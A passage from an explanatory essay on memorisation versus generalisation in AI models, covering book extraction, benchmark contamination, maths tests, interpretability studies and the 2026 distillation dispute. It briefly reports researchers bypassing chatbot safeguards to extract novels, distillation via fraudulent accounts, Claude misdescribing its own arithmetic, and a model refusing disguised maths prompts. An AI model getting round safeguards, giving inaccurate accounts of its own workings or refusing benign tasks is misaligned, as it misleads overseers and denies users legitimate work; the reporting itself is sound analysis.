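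Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this sort of output, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got long passages out of all four they tested (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They measured the share of each book that appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the figure was 95.8% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

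These were the striking cases; Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% of the text or less. Still, a feel for an author's style isn't enough to reproduce 95.8% of a novel. The authors who sued in the cases behind the two copyright rulings of June 2025 had little or no evidence of this kind, so the Copyright Alliance's complaint about regurgitation looks stronger now than it did then, at least for famous books.

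The extraction experiments weren't designed to test whether a model that can recite *Harry Potter* can also solve a new algebra problem. Reciting is less of a failure in a language model than in a student. A passage from the novel continues the same way on every web page that quotes it, so a model that has memorised the book will predict those pages better, including pages it has never seen.

### When memorising improves generalisation

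The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman made a more general version of this point in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). He defined memorisation by comparing a model trained on a particular example with one trained on the same data minus that example:

memorisation of example i = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

If the value is near 1, the model gets the example right only because it was in the training set. If it is near 0, the other examples were enough.

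Feldman's argument relies on the long tail of rare cases in many kinds of data. Suppose, for example, that a fifth of all bird photographs show one of 2,000 rare species, and that each of these species accounts for one photograph in 10,000. A random training set of 10,000 photographs will then contain about 736 of the rare species exactly once. Those species will make up about 7% of future photographs. A learner that stores the label of each single photograph can get many of that 7% right, while one that ignores a species because one photograph is too little evidence will get nearly all of them wrong.

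Some of the single examples will be mislabelled or very unusual, and the learner usually can't tell which, so it does best to store them all. Storing an odd example does little harm, because few future cases will be close enough to it for the stored label to matter. This helps to explain why a network that can memorise random labels might also generalise well. The noise it stores causes few errors, and the valid rare examples it stores help it with similar cases.

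A doctor who remembers the only patient she has seen with a rare disease is better prepared for the second. But she also has to recognise that he has the same disease, although he is older and has a different cough. She needs memory for the diagnosis and something more like Irene's talent to match the two cases. The argument therefore works only for a learner that has some of both, and the benefit is small if the data have few rare cases.

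This argument does not justify memorising a test, because a rare bird may turn up again, but nobody is likely to need the answer to a particular test question outside the test.

### Leaked questions and broken questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to twelve public Python projects. A model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Developers treated it as a standard measure of coding ability, and over six months the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

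One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that were not in the description. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

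The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over 15 rounds, to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some of the problems. In one case, Gemini did so from the problem's identification number alone. OpenAI compares this with students who see the questions and answers before a test. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who haven't seen them.

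Broken tests lower a skilled model's score, while leaked answers let a weak model pass problems it couldn't otherwise solve. The flawed problems in the audit come to about 82, or 16% of the whole set, so a skilled model that had seen none of them might have got stuck at around 84%. When a problem is both broken and leaked, remembering the answer may be the only way to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software.

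A programmer who knew that software well might have remembered the setting too, and nobody would call her a cheat. But a rising score on such problems is poor evidence that the models are becoming more skilled. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added, so we can't tell from the audit how well the models would have scored on a clean test.

OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro. It had found much less contamination there, and no model it tested could reproduce a complete repair. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems in that set were also broken, despite the lower contamination.

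### Rewriting the questions

When a test may have leaked, researchers can write a new one or alter the old one. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) distinguishes changing a question's numbers from changing only its wording. Suppose the training data included this question: "Ann has three boxes of 12 eggs and sells 10 eggs. How many are left?" The answer is 26. If each box now holds 15 eggs, the answer is 35, but a model that has memorised the question may still give 26. If only the wording changes, the answer is still 26, but the model may miss it because the question no longer matches the one it memorised. A model that works out the answer should get both versions right.

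Two studies from 2024 were based on GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. For one of them, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8% in the published version of the study. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, as would be expected if they had memorised part of it. The best models of the time scored only slightly lower on the new problems.

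To build GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy generally fell, and concluded that the models could not genuinely reason. In another version, they added an irrelevant clause, such as a remark about the size of the fruit in a counting problem, and accuracy dropped by as much as 65%.

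That dramatic result isn't clear evidence of memorised answers. School problems rarely include useless numbers, so a model (or a pupil) may have learned a general but bad procedure that uses every number it finds. *Reason from Future* (2025) tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model on GSM-Symbolic's basic variants and on its problems with one or two extra conditions. The model's accuracy fell on all of them, but extra conditions make a problem harder, and Irene would lose marks on harder problems too.

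The basic variants are the fairer test, and Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked whether the drops on them were real. A model that scores 80% on only 100 original questions has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a small fall could easily be chance. The 50 variants of a problem also aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that finds one of them hard will probably find the others hard. Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

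correct ~ variant + (1 | template)

The first term estimates how much the odds of a correct answer change when a question is a variant. The second accounts for some templates being harder than others. Of 20 openly available models from the original study, only 8 showed a statistically significant change.

The researchers also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said otherwise. A model that is bad at arithmetic with large numbers would do worse on the variants even if it had never seen GSM8K. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of four other ways of laying out the worked examples in the prompt. Number size accounted for half of the remaining significant cases. So GSM-Symbolic found a weakness in some models, but it was often poor arithmetic or sensitivity to the prompt, and most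 of the 20 models showed no clear weakness.

More recent models do better on altered questions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests on the same 100 problems, altered in several ways. When irrelevant material was added, performance collapsed for only one model, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models mostly handled changes in wording and format.

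Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They disguised each problem in 13 ways, for example by reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and told the model how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the disguises. For models with openly available weights, average accuracy across the disguises fell by up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised prompts, so its failures on those prompts reveal little about its competence.

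These results show that the best models don't depend on the exact wording of a problem. They are weaker evidence against memorised answers, because Golikov and colleagues left the numbers and answers unchanged. A model that had stored the answer could unscramble the problem, recognise it and recall the answer. The large drops may also occur because a model fails to unscramble the problem and never reaches the mathematics.

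*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models of that time all sometimes gave a remembered solution to a familiar puzzle after the researchers had slightly changed it. Suppose a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time. If the puzzle is changed so that the boat has room for everything, one crossing is enough, and a model that still lists seven has answered the original puzzle. The study found only marginal improvement in the newer models.

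The difference from the school problems may be due to how famous the questions are. Classic puzzles appear all over the web with their standard solutions, as passages of *Harry Potter* do, while a given GSM8K problem is much more obscure. If that is right, a model could be like Irene on most questions and like Ellie on the best-known ones. Training also matters. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models that had over-memorised their fine-tuning examples became less reliable on GSM8K when given a harmless opening such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together".

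### Questions that nobody had answered

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that nobody has answered. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such questions, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects them on a website that shows which are still open. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. But "open" on the website meant only that Bloom knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature. Finding them was useful, but it was the same kind of success as Ellie's.

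Better cases followed, but they were hard to judge individually. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro helped solve Erdős problem 281. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, earlier proofs may have influenced the answer, but the mathematician Terence Tao found the model's proof "rather different" from them. Tao also warned that people publicise successes and seldom report failures. In a database of attempts on Erdős problems, only one or two percent succeeded, mostly on the easier problems.

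In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a more controlled test for the research institute Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet connection, though it could search an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the run, but the attempt cost $405 at its actual prices, so the solution didn't count.

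One of the two solutions concerns sets of *n* different positive whole numbers. The problem is how many different primes must divide the sums you get by adding every pair in the set. For example, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives the sums 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, whose prime factors are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. Ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed minimum for a million numbers from about 14 primes to 1,000.

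In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000. Astra solved the problem about the primes four times, and on Bloom's first reading, the four proofs used three different arguments. A student reciting a memorised proof would presumably give the same one each time.

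A lookup table of any size would have scored zero on this test, so even two solutions show that Astra is not just Ellie with a bigger memory. The 66 failures aren't evidence that it is, since human mathematicians had failed on the same problems, often for decades. In some cases, Astra may have failed only to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI mentions an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that grew to 1.2 million lines when others translated it into Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

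The test will get weaker as solutions spread, because later models may train on them. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare models on the rest.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids the problem in another way, by using questions that its contributors have solved in their own research but whose solutions they haven't yet published. First Proof (2026) reports a test of five systems on ten such questions in October 2026. Astra got seven right, and the best system, which called Astra several times as its base model, got nine. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 got none. The higher scores are unsurprising, because these questions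 were known to have solutions of at most 12 pages and the answers didn't have to be in Lean.

Neither test shows how much of a solution is new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. Astra could have memorised thousands of techniques and succeeded by finding a combination that nobody had tried. Human mathematicians do this too, and journals publish the results. Combining known techniques is a transferable skill, but a different one from inventing new techniques. Some researchers are trying to study that difference by training models only on old text, which lets them control what a model could have read.

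For now, someone has to trace the ideas in each proof by hand, which is harder when the proof doesn't credit earlier work. Expert reviewers for First Proof judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions adequately credited earlier work. Bloom considers the most difficult of the five Erdős solutions to be a proof about how many connections a network can have before it must contain a given pattern. He expects it will take some time to work out how this proof relates to existing mathematics.

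## What have researchers found inside trained networks?

Researchers can trace the ideas in a model's proof to find out how it reached an answer. They can also look inside the model at the numbers it computes on the way. This is slow work, but test scores alone can be very misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on the game Connect Four. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks any of the seven columns at random, without keeping track of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column. A program that counts the discs in every column scores 100%. Their scores are almost the same, but the first program will make one illegal move after another near the end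 of a game.

### How to read a network

For each input, a network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. Unlike the weights, these change with every input.

In probing, researchers train a second, much simpler program to predict some fact from a network's activations. If the network is processing the moves of a board game, the fact might be whether square C4 holds a black disc. If the probe predicts this correctly for new games, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

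To test whether a network uses the information its activations seem to record, researchers alter the activations and watch the output. They can set some of them to zero or replace them with activations from a different input. If changing the supposed record of square C4 also changes the network's predicted moves to match the altered board, the network probably relies on that record.

### Adding on a circle

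The clearest case of a network learning a general method comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

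In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000, and needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Anyone who had tested it after 50,000 steps would have concluded that it had only memorised the training examples.

Such a long delay is not typical of all training. When the networks trained on more of the table, the two accuracies tended to rise together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

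In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network of this kind had learned. Their network added numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network does its addition on a circle. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two numbers, it combines their coordinates according to a rule from school trigonometry:

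cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by computing

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. Wrapping round needs no separate step, because 150 and 37 are the same point on the circle.

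With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For the sum 100 + 50 with k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 and the correct answer 37 scores 1. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. The weights and activations showed repeating wave patterns at those five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons (single numbers among the activations) in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula with just one frequency. The cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies badly hurt the network's performance, while removing the rest of the output, which was mostly noise, cut the loss by 70%.

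They could then watch the method develop. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data, and its results on held-out sums barely changed over the next 8,000. But during that second period, removing the five frequencies harmed its performance on the training sums more and more, so the network was already relying less on stored answers and more on the circle. The held-out results improved suddenly only after that, as the stored answers faded.

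Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, describes this as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one. Varma and colleagues used the idea in 2023 to predict that grokking could also reverse, and then observed the reversal. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the famous run on division grokked without it, although Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure.

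This network learned something like a perfect version of the two-digit rule from under a third of the table. It would pass any test of new cases, since its method works for every pair it can receive, but it can't add 200 and 300 because it has no symbols for them.

### Adding by many small rules

Large language models train on far messier material, and the findings about them are messier too. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with up to 70 billion weights: Pythia, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. The models had to answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps.

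In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to produce the answers. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made all the numbers in that range more likely answers. Others responded to a feature of just one of the numbers in the problem, such as whether it was even.

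No single rule of this kind yields 158, but several together can. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers that end in 8, and a third boosts answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they identified the pattern for 91% of the neurons that mattered most.

When researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't fit it. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

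On the problems the model got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer less support than on the problems it got right, even though slightly more neurons were relevant. Some rules also had gaps. For example, a neuron for even numbers might fail to respond to a few of them.

The paper contrasts these heuristics with a robust algorithm, but I think the difference is less sharp, because the circle method also combines several signals that are too imprecise on their own.

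But each of its five frequencies works for every pair of numbers, whereas each of the language models' rules works only for some. Pythia also showed no sign of grokking. Its rules built up gradually and were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage the researchers could usefully test.

Nikankin and colleagues point out that Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token. It therefore has no separate digits to line up and carry. A model that receives numbers digit by digit might add differently.

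In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude adds two numbers along parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that finds the last digit exactly. For 47 + 38, if the first path puts the sum in the eighties and the second finds that it ends in 5, the answer must be 85. When asked how it had added two numbers, however, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The mismatch is not very surprising, since the training text contains many explanations of carrying and no account of Claude's own calculations, but it means that a model's description of its own method is poor evidence of how it works.

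### A board inside the network

A network may also need to keep track of a situation. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, tested this with Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which placing a disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line. A square can change colour many times after someone has played on it, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like. The researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. There are far too many possible games for it to memorise.

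The network predicted legal moves in 99.94% of positions, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examined it. In the original study, the simplest probes classified squares as black, white or empty with 76 to 79% accuracy, and more complex ones reached 88 to 98%. A complex probe might compute part of the answer itself, which weakened the evidence. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that simple probes were more accurate when they classified pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players, and the same rule applies to each.

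The network also uses this information to predict moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that when researchers edit the board that the activations represent, the predicted moves change accordingly.

Later work has both strengthened and qualified the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes with guesses based on a record of past moves that ignores flipping, and found that the claim holds up best for "mine" and "theirs". But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by other researchers that found Othello-GPT's model of the game to be fragmented. These findings are compatible because a network could work out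 most of the board using many small rules.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had apparently learned as much of the board as they needed to predict moves.

That partial board was still useful for other tasks. A network trained to decide whether black or white had more discs reached 95.6% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it had not. This is a large benefit, though the paper emphasises the networks' shortcomings.

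### Good directions from a bad map

The Manhattan experiment described earlier, in which a model gave accurate directions but had no consistent map, comes from a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues. They used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a street network of 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on the shortest routes between such points, one on slightly varied shortest routes and one on random walks.

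All three models gave valid directions 96 to 99% of the time between pairs of places they had not trained on. The first found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Probes could also recover the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time, so by the usual standards the models seemed to have learned the city's layout.

The researchers then tried a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same place, the same turns are open to both, so a model with a true map should allow both the same continuations. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

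The impossible streets appeared when the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-wandering model's directions. To check whether a few errors could explain these streets, they took correct directions and added random mistakes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real one.

They also introduced detours, by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one:

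| Model trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The figures show how often the model still produced a valid route. The model in the first row failed badly on detours, which a test without them would have missed. The model in the second row, the one with the impossible map, handled detours almost perfectly, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a skill fragile. The training data probably explain much of the difference, because shortest routes never include recovering from a wrong turn. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games handled forced changes of move almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

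Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is now old, and the result may not hold for newer models.

### Predicting planets without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the shapes by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

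F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also covers problems that have nothing to do with orbits. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same advance. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the orbits in new ones almost perfectly.

They then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. It did badly, although the task should be easy for a system that already works with masses and distances. To see what law the network was following, they used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The software found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. When the researchers gave the true masses and distances to a much simpler program, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

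This comparison seems unfair because the simpler program was given each planet's mass, while the network couldn't work it out from the positions, since a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. The researchers partly dealt with this by supplying the force at two moments in each test system, after which only the distance varied. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits reveal more about both masses, but the formula was still wrong.

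In a smaller test, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the remaining moments were poor. All three models had surely encountered Newton's law in their training text, so they failed to recognise when it applied.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how it was built. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. A network of the same type learned the Newtonian model when it was built with a few general biases, such as towards smoothness in space and towards recent moments over distant ones. How much of the past the network could use also affected which model it learned. The 2025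 result therefore shows that a network can predict accurately without learning a general law, but it doesn't show that such networks can't learn one.

It also doesn't show that the original network had no transferable skill. The network predicted orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data. Kepler could do roughly the same, and he would also have failed the test on forces.

### Are people any more consistent?

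People also use patchy methods. Someone adding 47 and 38 in her head may turn them into 50 and 35, then use a different trick for the next sum. A taxi driver may know dozens of routes and still draw a poor map. Eric Mazur's physics students passed their exams using an assortment of tricks.

People also misdescribe what they do. An English speaker asked how to form a plural will probably say that you add an "s". But he adds an "s" sound to "cat" and a "z" sound to "dog", and has done so correctly since childhood without noticing. By Gilestro's standard of equal treatment, we can't deny that a model has a skill just because it uses a patchwork of rules or describes them wrongly.

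The patchwork gives us reason to expect failures in odd places and to look for them. Someone who doubts her mental arithmetic can check it by adding the columns on paper, which the models in Nikankin's experiments couldn't do because they had to answer at once. A current model can usually write out its working. Part of its method is then in the text, and studying the activations behind a single answer won't reveal that part.

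The size of the networks is a more serious limitation. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on a single task, and they warned that larger models use more mechanisms for much harder tasks. The orbit and street networks were larger but trained on only one kind of data. Some studies suggest that large language models do ordinary arithmetic with loose heuristics, while others, including Anthropic's, suggest that they use more structured paths. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that how these models do arithmetic is still an open question.

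## Is a model trained on another model's answers copying homework?

Othello-GPT learned from records of games, and the first large language models learned from human-written text. In distillation, a language model learns from another model's output instead. In 2026 the method became the subject of an international dispute. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026) summed up the dispute as homework copying, "millions of answers at a time".

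The same article quotes Pukar Hamal, founder of the security firm SecurityPal, who explains the comparison. One student goes to the lectures, reads the textbook and does the hard work, and another asks, "Can I just copy your work?" The article credits another of Hamal's remarks to CNBC, so CNBC probably published this one first too.

Comparing a model trained on another model's answers to a pupil who copies homework implies that the model has broken a rule and that it has learned nothing, since teachers set homework for the practice. In a classroom the two usually go together, but a pupil who steals the solutions manual and studies it every night has done something wrong and may still pass the exam honestly.

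### Who accused whom

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had reached the model through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
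|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records.

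The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that came close to the best American models on several tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology official, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. eWeek reports that Moonshot also rejected it.

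Kratsios said the government had information but did not include it in his post. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that AI researchers complained about the lack of evidence. OpenAI's Greg Brockman wouldn't confirm that Moonshot had distilled his company's models, saying it was too early to tell, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

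Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed K3's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them, as reported in The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is suggestive, but people post many of Claude's replies on the web, and K3 could have picked up the name there. A later study found that K3's output for certain prompts was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American open-weight model showed no such similarity to Claude. Even so, the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. The US government has not softened its position. In September its agencies warned about distillation by Chinese companies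 in general, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

Even if all of this is true, it isn't obvious what the distillers stole. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that a distiller never gets the teacher's weights or code. He argues that AI companies don't own the copyright in their models' replies, and that a reply any customer can get is hardly a trade secret. In his view, the companies have a better case over the false accounts, especially where someone used them to get back in after a ban. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

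Judge Alsup separated the same two matters in the copyright case against Anthropic, when he ruled that training on books was lawful but keeping pirated copies was not. How a company got its training data can determine whether it did wrong, but is very weak evidence of what the model learned.

### What a student model trains on

In the simplest kind of distillation, an engineer writes or collects many prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. She then fine-tunes the student model on the replies. After training, the student has to answer without the teacher.

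Hamal's comparison is weakest here. A pupil can copy an answer from one sheet of paper to another without remembering any of it. A student model can copy only by changing its weights, and those changes also affect its answers to other questions. They may amount to a lookup table or to something much more useful, depending partly on what the teacher supplies.

Suppose a teacher model supplies only the final answer, $50, to the question "A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?" Many rules give that answer, including "add ten dollars", and the student model needs a lot of examples to eliminate the bad ones. If the teacher also supplies its working (the sale price is 80% of the original, so the original is 40 ÷ 0.8, or $50), the student trains on every step and will tend to write out similar steps for new discount problems.

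Florian Tramèr, who studies machine learning security at ETH Zurich, made this point with his own homework comparison, also reported by eWeek. He said it is much harder to learn from a mathematics book that gives only the final answers than from one that goes through every step. His comparison, in which the student model is a reader rather than a cheat, fits the experiments better.

Solutions that work well for people can be bad training material for a model. *Didactic to Constructive* (2026) reports that training a model directly to imitate human experts' solutions fails, because experts leave gaps that they expect a human reader to fill. The paper proposes expanding the solutions into detailed reasoning of the sort a model would produce, and training on that. Stronger models also don't always give better explanations. In another experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights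 to explain solutions, and scored it by how well a student model then understood them. Students trained on its explanations did better than those trained on the reasoning of much larger models.

The working can be useful even when the answer is wrong. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its average over four sets of test problems rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they used only solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the average still rose to 63.1%. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps did significantly more damage than using wrong answers. A pupil who copied wrong answers would get no marks, so the model's improvement can't have come mainly from copying answers. The model may have learned how to lay out a long argument and drawn most of the mathematics from its pretraining.

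### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The original form of distillation uses more information than an answer sheet contains. Quanta Magazine traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Google researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who wanted to compress a large network, or several networks working together, into a single small network. They trained the small network to match the probability the large one gave to every option.

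A network first computes a raw score *z* for each option. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

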